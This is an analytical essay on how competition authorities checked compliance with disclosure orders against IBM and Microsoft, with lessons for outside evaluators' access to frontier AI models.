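# Verifying compelled technical disclosure: what antitrust enforcement teaches about outside access to frontier AI models

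## What disclosure orders demand and why compliance is hard to check

A disclosure order is a binding order or undertaking that requires a firm to publish technical information, license it to outsiders or open an interface to them. Competition authorities use such orders against dominant firms whose products other companies' products have to work with. Disk drives may need to work with IBM's mainframes, for example, and office servers with Windows PCs. Once the order is in force, someone has to check whether the firm's disclosure is complete, accurate and usable. Much the same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where outside organisations that test the most capable models depend on the developers for access.

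### APIs, protocols and the firms that control them

An API, or application programming interface, is the defined set of calls by which one program uses another. For example, a word processor relies on the operating system to read the disk. It calls the system's function for opening files, supplies the file's name in the agreed form, and gets back either the file or an error.

A protocol is the set of rules for the messages two computers exchange, such as those between a Windows PC and a server. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), which settled the US government's case against Microsoft, lists what these rules govern: the format, semantics (meaning), timing and sequencing of messages, and error control. A programmer needs all of these, because a server that sends the right messages in the wrong order, or has no rule for handling a lost message, does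 not work.

When most offices run one company's operating system, few will buy a rival's server unless it follows that company's protocols. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) restates its earlier finding that a server vendor cannot viably stay on the market without interoperating with Windows networks. The Commission had already rejected reverse engineering, or working out the protocols by experiment, as a workable route for Microsoft's competitors.

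A firm ordered to disclose has reasons to do the job badly. It pays for the documentation while its rivals benefit, and even a short delay is worth money. IBM made a more respectable case against early disclosure in the early 1980s, which *A Tale of Two EC Cases* (Vickers, 2008), written by a former junior economist on IBM's team, recounts. IBM argued that an innovator has only a brief period before imitators who never paid for the development catch up, and that disclosing interfaces early shortens this period and so weakens the incentive to invent. Its lawyers included diagrams of the inside of a Rubik's Cube to show that the interfaces could be the cleverest part of a design. The argument has some force, but it also gives a firm that believes it a reason to treat every late or thin document as extra lead time over its rivals.

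Documentation can also be bad without bad faith, though. Engineers inside a company can read the source code and ask the colleague who wrote it, so they seldom have to write down what everyone around them knows. The Commission's experts found in 2005 that Microsoft's documents assumed familiarity with Microsoft's own programming environment. An outsider cannot tell whether a gap of that sort is accidental or deliberate.

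### IBM's undertaking of 1984 and the orders that followed

The European orders begin with IBM. In December 1980 the Commission sent the company a 378-page statement of objections, prompted by seven complaints, including one from Amdahl, which made IBM-compatible processors. The charge on interfaces was largely about timing. IBM's policy was to withhold interface changes in a new product until it shipped the first unit to a customer, so rivals could start designing compatible parts only when IBM's own were already in use.

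IBM settled by signing an undertaking on 1 August 1984. It agreed to supply interface information for new hardware in its System/370 mainframe range within 120 days of announcing a product, or at general availability if that came sooner. For software, it would do so as soon as the interfaces were "reasonably stable". It would also disclose what competitors needed to connect their systems to its network architecture. IBM did not have to disclose product design information, including some interfaces internal to its own products, and it could charge a reasonable and non-discriminatory royalty for information protected by intellectual property law. These terms left much to IBM's judgment, because its own engineers knew best when an interface had become stable and which information was product design rather than something competitors needed to attach a device.

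The parties themselves gave differing accounts of how well the settlement worked. Papers Past's *IBM to help others* reported IBM's chairman, John Opel, as saying at the time that it put the matter behind the company without requiring significant change. The following year, Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) carried IBM's statement that nobody had yet asked for more details of its new Sierra machines, and a Commission official's remark that the undertaking might not be very useful at that stage. By December 1988 the two sides were extending the arrangement and calling it "an effective vehicle" for settling questions about connecting rival equipment, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The lack of requests in 1985 could mean that the documents were excellent, that they were useless, or that rivals had lost interest. The Commission never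 published a decision in the case, and Vickers calls the official record thin.

Later orders left much more evidence. The US judgment of 2002 required Microsoft to disclose APIs and license protocols, and US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation [Browser and Middleware] Settlement Information* lists joint reports on its compliance from 2003 to 2011. The European Commission issued its own order against Microsoft in March 2004. In its *Formal Commitments* (2011), IBM promised spare parts and machine code updates to independent firms that maintain its mainframes, and described the promise as a record of what it already did. Regulators have also imposed access duties on American local telephone companies, banks and, in the 2020s, Apple and Google.

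### Four tests of a disclosure

A disclosure can fail in four separate ways, so there are four tests:

- Completeness: the firm has disclosed everything within the scope of the order.
- Accuracy: what the firm has disclosed matches how the system really behaves.
- Usability: a competent outsider can do the intended work with what the firm disclosed, in reasonable time.
- Parity: outsiders get access as good as the firm gives its own products or staff.

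The two Microsoft orders contain versions of all four. The European Commission required "complete and accurate specifications", descriptions of what the software must do, but let Microsoft withhold its source code, which determines how the software does it. The Commission's 2005 decision adopted a demanding engineering standard for completeness, under which a specification gives the system's response to every realizable class of input, including invalid input. The American order addresses usability in its definition of documentation, which covers all the information "a person of ordinary skill in the art" needs to make effective use of an API.

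The two orders differ on parity. The US District Court for the District of Columbia measured API documents against the precision and detail that Microsoft customarily provided in its published developer library. The Commission used Microsoft's own server products as the standard, so rivals had to be able to interoperate "on an equal basis" with them. The Commission's standard is stricter when a firm's product teams know more than its public manuals contain. It is also harder to check, because someone has to find out what those teams know.

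A hypothetical protocol shows how a disclosure can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a dominant firm sells a server that stores office documents, and programs on PCs communicate with it using five types of message: OPEN, LIST, FETCH, STORE and CLOSE. The server either carries out each request or returns an error code. Code 17 means that the server is moving the file to another disk and the program should try again in two seconds. The firm publishes a description of the five messages but leaves out code 17. When its own PC program receives the code, it waits and retries. A rival's programmers don't know what the code means, so their program gives up and reports that the file is unavailable.

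That omission fails completeness, and probably usability and parity as well. With small changes to the story, each test fails alone:

| Test failed | What the firm does | Why the other three tests come out well |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It leaves out code 17, and its own programmers work from the same document. | Every statement in the document is true. All programs, the firm's included, treat 17 as an unknown fault, reconnect and get the file. |
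| Accuracy | It describes code 17 but gives the wait as ten seconds, and its own programmers rely on that figure. | No entry is missing. Every program that follows the document works, slightly and equally slowly. |
| Usability | It describes everything correctly across 4,000 pages of unindexed tables, with no examples. The original programmers have left, and their successors have only the same pages. | Every rule is there and is true, and the firm's staff struggle as much as anyone. A month's work takes two years. |
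| Parity | It publishes a full, correct and clear document six months after giving it to its own programmers. | Outsiders can confirm every line and build from it without trouble. Their product reaches customers half a year late. |

### The outsider does not know what is missing

Accuracy is the easiest of the four to check from outside, because a tester can compare each statement in a document with how the running system behaves. An authority can check usability by hiring a competent outsider and seeing how much they can do with the document. Checking parity requires some access to information inside the firm. Completeness is hard to check because it requires a list of everything that should be disclosed, which only the firm can readily produce.

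In the invented case, an expert who reads the document finds descriptions of five messages and no sign that anything is missing. Testing may not help much either. If the server sends code 17 at random in one request out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. A tester has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it in 1,000 requests and needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the server sends code 17 only while an administrator is replacing a disk, a tester who never replaces a disk will never see it, however many requests they send. A tester who does find code 17 still can't tell whether the document omits other codes.

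The central difficulty in enforcing any disclosure order is that the outsider does not know what is missing, and the firm that does know, or could find out, is the one under investigation. Lawful exceptions make checking harder. The US judgment, for instance, let Microsoft withhold details whose disclosure would compromise the security of particular installations of anti-piracy, anti-virus or encryption systems. A checker who finds a gap may therefore have to decide whether the firm was entitled to leave it, relying mainly on information from the firm itself.

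### The same difficulty with frontier AI models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes an AI model or system as frontier if it is general-purpose and at most a year behind the best in existence. An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests such models or reviews the developer's safety claims. It might check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether the safeguards against that work as the developer describes.

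Evaluators usually work through structured access, meaning they can use a model or its records under set conditions without receiving a copy of the model. They usually connect through an API on the developer's servers, and the terms usually come from a private contract rather than an order. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things these arrangements have to settle: how deep the evaluator's access to the model goes, what information comes with it, and how long the evaluator has.

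The depth of an evaluator's access to a model is described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the raw reasoning text a model produces before its answer. White-box access extends to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and to the activity inside the model as it runs.

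The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues classify raw reasoning as black-box access and use grey-box for information such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses grey-box for access to the logs, prompts and tool-use records surrounding a deployed model, but not its internals. A developer's statement that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access" is therefore nearly uninformative unless the developer also lists what it provided.

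An evaluator is in one respect worse placed than Microsoft's rivals were. If a rival builds a product from bad documents, the product breaks, and the rival at least learns that something is wrong. An evaluator who looks for a dangerous ability and does not find it cannot tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability, the tests were too weak, or the access was defective. Tests can be too weak because, as Charnock and colleagues note, sampling replies cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. So the evaluator has to ask questions about the access before relying on anything learned through it.

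Model substitution occurs when a developer gives the evaluator a different model from the one named, or an altered version of it. This can happen innocently, because developers keep changing a model in the weeks before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that the tested version may end up too different from the one the public gets.

Evaluators may receive logs, transcripts and the developer's own test results, but it is hard to tell whether these records are complete, because a missing transcript leaves no more trace than code 17 did. A developer might, for example, report only the results from tests with its safeguards switched on. Every figure would be correct, but the reader would not learn how the model behaves once somebody gets past the safeguards.

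The firm's own staff may see more than outside evaluators if they can run a version of the model without safety training, switch off the filters on inputs and outputs, or keep testing for months. Short testing periods also make access less usable. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

How well an outsider can answer these questions depends on how much they must take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they put the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

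Competition authorities have had longer to work on the problem. They and the experts they appoint have drawn on seven kinds of evidence:

- Expert reading: specialists go through the documents and log what is missing, wrong or unclear.
- Building from the documents: engineers try to write working software from the disclosure alone.
- Trials by a stand-in customer: a tester poses as an ordinary user of the interface and runs real transactions through it.
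- Conformance tests: automated checks compare an interface's behaviour with its published standard.
- Performance figures: the firm publishes speeds, failures and downtime, sometimes beside the figures for its own service.
- Complaints: outsiders who depend on the interface report what they asked for and what they got.
- Internal records: investigators read the firm's source code, correspondence and logs to learn what its own staff knew and had.

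## Expert review and trial building: Microsoft in the United States, 2002 to 2011

The American settlement with Microsoft gave three software experts access to the company's source code and staff so they could check what it disclosed. By the time the court's supervision ended in 2011, they and their engineers had logged thousands of faults in the documents Microsoft wrote for outside developers. They looked for faults by reading the documents closely, building software from them, and comparing them with recorded network traffic.

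### The order and the Technical Committee

The US District Court for the District of Columbia entered its judgment in November 2002, and two sections of it deal with disclosure. Section III.D covers APIs, the calls through which programs obtain services from Windows. Microsoft had to publish the APIs used by its own programs, such as Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player, so that rival browsers and media players could use them too. For a major new version of one of these programs, the disclosure was due by the last major test release. For a new version of Windows, it was due with the first test release that was offered to subscribers of Microsoft's developer network or distributed in at least 150,000 copies.

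Section III.E required Microsoft to make available, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, every protocol that a Windows PC used, without extra software, to communicate with Microsoft's server operating system. Microsoft set up a licensing programme that gave licensees technical documentation of the protocols. Nearly all the work on documents over the following years concerned this section.

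The judgment created a Technical Committee of three software design and programming experts to check compliance. The plaintiffs (the federal government and a group of states) chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Either side could object to a choice only if the person did not meet the eligibility rules. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, a member could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not work for either during the term or for two years after it. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, an index of the court filings, lists Harry Saal and Franklin Fite Jr. as nominees in November 2002 and Edward Stritter in January 2003.

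Committee members could interview any Microsoft employee, copy any document, use any system the staff could use, and "study, interrogate and interact with" the source code. Microsoft gave them an office on its campus and paid their fees and the cost of the staff and consultants they hired. But the plaintiffs approved the terms, and Microsoft could contest an expense only by proving to the court that it was unreasonable.

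In return for this access, Microsoft got a promise that the Technical Committee's (TC's) work would not become evidence against it. When the plaintiffs ask the court to enforce the judgment, "no work product, findings or recommendations by the TC may be admitted" for any purpose. Members also could not testify or make public statements about their work. If the plaintiffs had wanted to prove in court that Microsoft had left out a protocol, they would have had to establish the omission again, using their own right to inspect source code and question staff.

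Such a bar has some merit, because an engineer may explain a fault more freely to someone who cannot repeat the explanation in court. But it makes a threat of enforcement slower and more expensive to carry out, and the firm knows that. In practice the judge did see the Committee's counts of faults, because the plaintiffs included them in the status reports they filed jointly with Microsoft.

### Building, comparing and reading

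By June 2005 the Committee had started building prototypes to test Microsoft's documentation, a method the plaintiffs described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2005). For each task the licensing programme covered, such as serving files, engineers tried to write a prototype server on a non-Microsoft system that could communicate with ordinary Windows PCs. They could use only the documents licensees received, Microsoft's online developer library and other public material. If an engineer got stuck, or a prototype failed although it followed the documents, the documents probably contained a fault. The Committee reported each fault to Microsoft as a technical documentation issue, meaning an apparent error, an omission or some other change the documents needed.

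The Committee hired 12 people for this and the related checking, nine of them design engineers, and Microsoft funded the larger budget. They had submitted about 200 issues by June 2005. Building tests usability directly, because the engineers do what a licensee would. But it is slow, and an engineer who builds only some of a protocol's functions may miss faults in the rest.

The traffic comparison grew out of a Microsoft project called Troika. It relied on parsers, programs that split a recorded message into its fields. The Committee would record the messages passing between PCs and servers in Microsoft's test laboratories and compare them systematically with the documents. A mismatch could mean that the documents needed correcting.

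The Committee had difficulty recording enough of the right traffic. In January 2006 it captured about 40 terabytes in Microsoft's Indian laboratories, the plaintiffs reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (February 2006). It collected less than it could have because it had learned late how the laboratory in Pune was configured. It then discovered that Microsoft also did significant testing outside the two laboratories the company had identified as its central sites.

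The Committee analysed the forty terabytes of recordings and found that their coverage of the protocols was "quite low", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (May 2006). A protocol that nobody uses during the test leaves no messages to record. To improve coverage, the Committee would have had to find other sources of traffic, and the plaintiffs postponed deciding whether to try.

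Engineers can read the documentation without a running system, so they can review pages that no prototype or recording would cover. But a false statement can be clear, and a reader will not notice the error without checking the statement against the source code or a working server.

A protocol with no document at all is harder to find, because a reader has nothing to read and a builder may not know the protocol exists. Microsoft therefore audited Windows for protocols, calling the exercise Project Sydney. The Committee hired one consulting firm to review the audit and another to develop software that searched the Windows source code. The plaintiffs reported the results in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (February 2008). After further staff training, Microsoft added 30 items to the audit's database and identified three more protocols, which it called relatively obscure,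 for the licensing programme. The source-code search also found protocols, or parts of protocols, that the audit or the documents had missed. Microsoft agreed to add six of these to both the audit and the documents.

These numbers are small beside more than 20,000 pages of documentation, which suggests that the audit had caught most of what it should have. But getting there took more than five years from the judgment. The search, which required the source code, was also the Committee's best evidence on whether the documentation was complete, because it did not start from Microsoft's own list of protocols.

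### The 60-day rule and the figures for 2006

The Committee gave each issue a high, medium or low priority and sent it to Microsoft. Microsoft investigated and proposed a fix, which the Committee accepted or sent back. Microsoft then put the agreed change into a monthly revision of the documents, and the Committee checked that the published text contained it. At first each step had a short deadline that depended on the issue's priority. By February 2006 the Committee had submitted over 1,000 issues, and more than 700 were still open, about two-thirds of them medium priority.

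That month the plaintiffs agreed to loosen the deadlines after Microsoft offered licensees its server source code at no extra cost. The Committee's engineers would now look for an answer in the code or public sources before asking Microsoft. If they found one, they sent Microsoft the question and the apparent answer, and Microsoft promised to use its best efforts to correct the document. If they could not find one and the gap was blocking their work, Microsoft had 60 days to resolve the issue to the Committee's satisfaction.

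The plaintiffs reasoned that the engineers would be working under more realistic conditions, since licensees could now read the code too. But according to the Department of Justice's February 2008 report, only five of the 47 licensees had taken up the offer of source code access. The rest had to rely on the documents alone, and the Committee's prototypes had become a weaker test of whether the documents were good enough for that.

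The Committee placed 71 outstanding issues under the 60-day rule. In the Department of Justice's May 2006 report, the plaintiffs said that only five of Microsoft's first 58 proposed fixes (9 percent) completely resolved the issue. Microsoft added senior engineers and stricter quality checks. About 35 percent of the next 17 fixes succeeded, and about 66 percent of the latest 37 appeared to. The batches were small and may not have been equally difficult, so the exact rate of improvement is uncertain, but a rise from 9 to 66 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, by 8 May Microsoft had closed only 18 of the 60-day issues, and another 57 were open past their deadline.

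Microsoft had "closed" a significant number of the issues that had no fixed deadline, but when the Committee examined a sample of its replies, slightly less than one-third fully resolved the issue. If that sample was typical, Microsoft's count of closed issues was about three times the number it had fully resolved. The Committee hired a consultant to audit the replies from then on.

Microsoft denied that any of this was a breach. In February 2006 it told the court that it had always been confident of its compliance, and that technical documentation tends to improve as people use it. Most manuals do improve with use, but that does not explain why 53 of 58 proposed corrections failed to fix the problem completely.

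### The rewrite

In the spring of 2006 Microsoft gave the problem to Robert Muglia, the senior vice president who ran its server software business. He and his team concluded that fixing issues one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future, and Microsoft decided to rewrite much of the documentation. The company said the work was difficult partly because it was describing old technology after the fact, often when the engineers responsible had moved to other work or left.

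The parties first had to agree on a specification for the new documents, based on one Microsoft had recently agreed with the European Commission's monitoring trustee. They would then set a schedule, Microsoft would rewrite the documents for each protocol, and the new documents would be tested. The plaintiffs warned the court that the number of open issues might rise in the meantime even if all went well, because Microsoft's engineers would be writing new documents instead of fixing old ones.

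The plaintiffs wanted one person to be answerable for the work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006) proposed a clause requiring Microsoft to keep Muglia in charge until the court ordered otherwise, and to make him available at hearings. He was still managing the project in 2011. Microsoft also opened an interoperability laboratory where licensees could test their software with Microsoft engineers on hand, and ran "plug-fests", where several companies tested their products together.

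Microsoft also had a financial incentive to complete the documents. From 1 April 2006 it credited licensees with all the royalties they owed, and it had to continue until the plaintiffs judged the documents for a licensee's protocols "substantially complete". In exchange, it asked licensees to report any errors they found. The credit spared licensees from paying for defective documents, but it probably put only modest pressure on Microsoft, since only 12 companies were then selling products on which they owed royalties.

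The rewrite could not be finished before the judgment expired in November 2007, so Microsoft consented to extend Section III.E by two years. It also agreed not to oppose a further extension of up to three years. The original judgment allowed a one-time extension for wilful and systematic violations, but the plaintiffs said they were not accusing Microsoft of these. Without Microsoft's consent, they would have had to prove such violations, and they could not have used the Committee's findings to do so.

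By early 2008 Microsoft had delivered the rewritten documents for the individual protocols, and about 650 people were working on the documentation and its European counterpart. The two sides then disagreed about how much explanation an outsider needed. A server uses many protocols together, and the Committee's builders had found "time and time again" that they could not implement them without an account of how they interacted. Microsoft answered that its existing documents were fully usable and that the Committee was asking for more than the judgment required, but it wrote the additional documents anyway. A reviewer who reads one document at a time can easily miss this fault, because each document can be complete and correct while a developer still cannot build a working server from the whole set.

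The last of these "system documents" was due in June 2009. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (April 2009), the documents would be "substantially complete" if, on an initial reading, they covered the required information reasonably thoroughly and comprehensibly. The plaintiffs expected thousands of issues to remain even then, so they extended Section III.E again, to 12 May 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (December 2009) announced that the documents had met the standard. Microsoft could then end the royalty credit and resume charging while the plaintiffs continued to check the documents.

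### Whether reading found faults faster

At the start of 2009 the Committee moved its engineers from building prototypes and comparing traffic to reading the documents. By April the plaintiffs reported that the Committee was finding issues faster, as they had expected. Four monthly counts show the scale of the change. They come from the February 2008 and December 2009 reports and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (October 2010) and *Joint Status Report* (January 2011). Priority 1 is the most urgent.

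| Month | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | All issues submitted by the Committee | Share in priority 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 9 | 43 | 5 | 57 | 16% |
| November 2009 | 173 | 354 | 274 | 801 | 22% |
| September 2010 | 122 | 362 | 97 | 581 | 21% |
| December 2010 | 1,776 | 3,409 | 284 | 5,469 | 32% |

The Committee submitted 14 times as many issues in November 2009 as in January 2008. New documents could account for a good part of the rise, so it does not show that reading the documentation is 14 times as productive as building from it. Microsoft had been delivering the system documents and new documentation for Windows 7, and the total had grown from over 20,000 pages to nearly 30,000. That is an increase of only about half, but the new pages may well have contained more undiscovered faults than pages the engineers had already worked through. The monthly counts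 do not separate issues found in new pages from those found in old ones.

The priorities assigned to the issues give little evidence that readers log trivial faults that a builder would ignore. The share of issues in priority 1 rose slightly between January 2008 and November 2009, although there were only nine such issues in January 2008 and the Committee set the priorities itself.

The issue count from December 2010 is better evidence about reading. The Committee had agreed to stop submitting issues on 1 January 2011. Microsoft had met an earlier target almost a month ahead of schedule, so the Committee's staff could stop helping with old issues and spend December reading, and they worked a lot of overtime. They submitted 5,469 issues that month, compared with an average of 619 a month over the previous three months. The plaintiffs said that the engineers had read many more pages and that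 the number of issues per page had stayed in its usual range.

If so, the monthly count depended mainly on how much the Committee read. Moving engineers to reading in 2009 therefore plausibly sped up discovery, though nobody can say by how much. This does not show that reading can replace building. The prototype work revealed the need for the system documents, and one such finding may matter more than hundreds of missing details.

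The steady rate per page also meant that the pages nobody had read closely were probably no better than those read in December or in earlier months. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly raised this concern at a hearing on 19 January 2011. She had accepted that the documents would never be perfect but had expected the number of issues to become small. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Status Conference* (2011), the December figure gave her "an abrupt jolt".

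Adam Severt, for the Justice Department, replied that the Committee had planned its reading around the most significant documents and had gone beyond its plan, so any remaining faults would matter much less. Muglia pointed out that people outside Microsoft and the Committee were reporting only about 15 issues a month, despite more than 550,000 downloads. That is some evidence that many of the Committee's issues did not trouble working developers. But licensees usually asked Microsoft questions rather than logging issues themselves, and most of the questions never became issues, as Microsoft had explained in the April 2009 report. The figure would also have left out any developer who gave up.

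### Estimating the faults nobody has found

If two people review the same document independently, a simple calculation gives an estimate of how many defects remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The following figures are invented.

Suppose reviewer A finds 60 defects and reviewer B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. B has found 30 of A's 60, or half. If B finds half of all defects, then B's 50 must be about half the total, which is therefore about 100. In general:

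estimated total = (A's defects × B's defects) ÷ defects found by both = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Between them the reviewers have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different defects, so about 20 remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a defect A missed as one A found. That is usually too optimistic, because some defects are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose a document contains 50 obvious defects and 150 obscure ones. Each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious defect and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each finds 60 defects, and 42 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 86, which would leave about eight undiscovered, when the true number is 122. The estimate is also too low when reviewers use the same checklist or compare notes, because their lists overlap more than independent lists would.

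The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the first half of the document and B on the second, they will find few of the same defects, however thorough they are. With only 10 defects in common instead of 30, the formula gives a total of 300. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If the reviewers had 25 defects in common, the estimate of unfound defects would rise from 20 to 35, and if they had 35 in common, it would fall to about 11.

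The calculation misses some defects. If a protocol has no document, neither reader can find it, so its absence does not affect the overlap between their findings. The document must also stay the same between the two reviews, which would have been awkward because Microsoft was publishing revisions every few weeks. Someone has to decide, too, when two differently worded entries describe the same defect.

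An authority could reduce some of these problems by having one team build from a fixed version of the documents while another reads the same version, because the two teams would be less likely to miss the same defects. Moving all the engineers to reading may find more defects in a month, but it leaves only one team's list of defects. Even with both lists, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum unless the teams have divided the work between them.

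### The documents when the judgment expired

On 31 December 2010, 6,018 issues raised by the Committee were active, many times the previous peak. With no new ones coming in, Microsoft and the Committee closed them quickly. By 15 April 2011, 492 issues were still active, including those raised by Microsoft and licensees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (April 2011). A week later, only 34 remained open outside one subject area, where the Committee had taken over the documents and was revising them.

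The fall from thousands to dozens shows how fast the two sides could repair known faults, but not how many remained undiscovered, because the Committee had stopped submitting issues. Taking over the last documents was efficient, but the people appointed to check Microsoft's work were now writing part of it. Microsoft agreed to publish their version without substantive changes.

The plaintiffs concluded that the documents were "of sufficient completeness and quality" to make the protocols available for third parties to use. They let the judgment expire on 12 May 2011 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12*, 2011). Microsoft said it would keep improving the documents and try to resolve the remaining issues.

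At the end, 49 companies held licences, and Microsoft understood that 24 of them were shipping products. In June 2005 there had been 23 licensees, nine of them shipping. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Microsoft put the documents online free of charge in February 2008, and after that companies needed a licence only for its patents. The increase in licensees shipping products suggests that the documents had become usable for at least some purposes. The documents alone may not explain all of the increase, since 23 of the 49 licensees were also receiving free support from a technical account manager at Microsoft.

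## Trustee reports and daily fines: Microsoft in the European Union, 2004 to 2012

The European Commission's order covered much the same technology as the American one, but Microsoft had not agreed to it. The Commission could fine Microsoft for each day of noncompliance only if it could show that the documents were inadequate. In the American case, Microsoft consented to extending the protocol section of the order, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove a violation to extend it.

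### The 2004 decision

On 24 March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by refusing, since October 1998, to disclose "Interoperability Information" to companies that made work group servers, which run an office's shared files, printers and user accounts. In its penalty decision of November 2005, the Commission restated the definition of this information as "complete and accurate specifications for all the Protocols" that Windows servers use to provide those services. This definition included messages between servers, whereas the American order covered only those between a PC and a server.

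Article 5 of the 2004 decision required Microsoft to make the information available within 120 days to anyone interested in developing and distributing work group servers, and to let them use it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Microsoft also had to keep the information up to date. Within 60 days it had to tell the Commission what it planned to do, and by the 120-day deadline it had to report what it had done.

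Microsoft also had to let companies inspect the documents before buying a licence. A buyer can't judge technical information without reading it, but may not need to pay for it after reading it. Microsoft's first evaluation agreement allowed eight hours of reading and then barred the engineers who had done it from working on communications protocols for a year. Few companies would accept those terms.

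The Commission objected, and by June 2005 Microsoft was offering either three days at one of its own facilities, with no bar on similar work afterwards, or 30 days of electronic access, with such a bar. Four companies chose the three-day option. The Commission then used its formal powers to ask those companies what they had found, so the evaluation scheme gave it evidence about compliance as well as informing buyers.

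All this happened well after the original deadline. The Commission had held off enforcing the order while Microsoft asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, to suspend it. The court's president refused on 22 December 2004. The Commission had asked for the documents in July 2004. Microsoft replied in October that the decision did not oblige it to give them to the Commission, but supplied them in December.

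### Messages without their consequences

The Commission's first technical advisers, a firm called OTR, spent three days with the documents and reported in June 2005, then again in September on a more accessible version. A programmer could learn from the documents what types of message existed, but often not when to send them, in what order, or what each one changed on the machine that received it. OTR had to guess most of the sequences from the messages' names. It could safely assume that a message with REQUEST in its name came before one with REPLY, but few cases were that obvious.

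One set of pages explained that a PC and a server exchange backup copies of a master encryption key, but not what the server does with the copy. A rival could therefore have built a server that received the key correctly and then mishandled it. To learn how the server should handle the key, the rival's engineers would have had to run a long series of experiments on working Windows machines, which the Commission had ordered disclosure partly to spare them.

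The four companies gave similar accounts. One complained that the documents did not explain how two machines recover after a failed exchange, and another called them a "bag of nails and loose parts". The companies were prospective competitors with an interest in getting more information for less money, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence. OTR had no product to sell and reached the same view, which makes their complaints more credible.

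Much of the dispute was about what a protocol specification has to contain. Microsoft had documented what it called "on the wire" information, meaning the contents of the messages. It argued that anything further would reveal how Windows worked internally. The Commission answered that its decision never used the phrase "on the wire", and that a specification could describe a message's effects on the rest of the system without including source code.

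The Commission's argument was stronger. Two servers can send identical messages and still behave differently, and a customer whose new password works on only one of them would not consider them interoperable. Microsoft also knew how to write fuller documents, since OTR noted that the company's existing specification for an older file-sharing protocol was of a higher standard than anything it had produced under the order.

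### The trustee and TAEUS

In July 2005 the Commission created the post of monitoring trustee, an independent expert who would report to it on Microsoft's compliance. It appointed Neil Barrett, a computer scientist, from a shortlist that Microsoft had drawn up. Barrett's first two reports supported the formal charges the Commission brought that December. According to the Commission's press release on the charges, *Microsoft hangt een dagelijkse boete boven het hoofd bij niet-uitvoering besluit*, he concluded that programmers attempting a real development project would be "wholly and completely unable to proceed". He called using Microsoft's documents "absolutely frustrating, time-consuming and ultimately fruitless", and thought they needed a drastic overhaul.

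Microsoft delivered a revised version on 29 December, and Barrett met its engineers for two days at the end of January 2006. His next report appears in the European Commission's March release, *Kroes maant Microsoft opnieuw om te voldoen aan eisen Europese Commissie*. He considered the documents slightly improved but still unusable, with "nothing substantial" added.

The Commission had also hired TAEUS, a firm that specialises in reverse engineering and valuing intellectual property, to examine the documents and Barrett's reports. TAEUS found passages that were "self-contradictory" or "devoted to obsolete functionality". It concluded that Microsoft had written the documents "primarily to maximize volume (page count) while minimizing useful information". Reviewers can establish that a document is long and unhelpful, but they can't tell from the text why its authors wrote it that way. The American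 experience suggests that Microsoft struggled because it was describing old software whose programmers were often no longer working on it.

Barrett and TAEUS both objected to Microsoft's apparent assumption that users would report faults for it to correct. TAEUS compared this to delivering a car without wheels, then supplying the wheels when the customer complains but leaving the customer to discover that there is no engine. Barrett accepted that some bugs are unavoidable but said that producing suitable documents was Microsoft's job. The American committee used fault reports to repair the documents, which works only once the documents are good enough for someone to start building from them.

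The Commission's releases give these conclusions without describing the tests behind them, including which functions Barrett's team tried to build, how many programmers took part and how long they spent. The American status reports counted faults and failed fixes, so an outsider could see whether the documents were improving. Barrett's verdict was clearer and more useful for imposing a fine, but it gave little idea of how much work Microsoft had left.

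### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft argued that it had complied and that the Commission kept changing its demands. In a news story that December, Taylor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, said the company had answered more than 100 requests, yet after each change "the Commission moves the goal post". Microsoft (2005) also complained that the Commission had brought its charges without reading documents that Microsoft had revised only the week before in response to six-day-old feedback.

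The complaint about timing was fair, but Barrett later reviewed the revised documents and found them little better. A Commission spokesman told the Associated Press that Microsoft's latest letter had promised little beyond corrected web links and formatting (*EU threatens Microsoft with penalties*, 2005).

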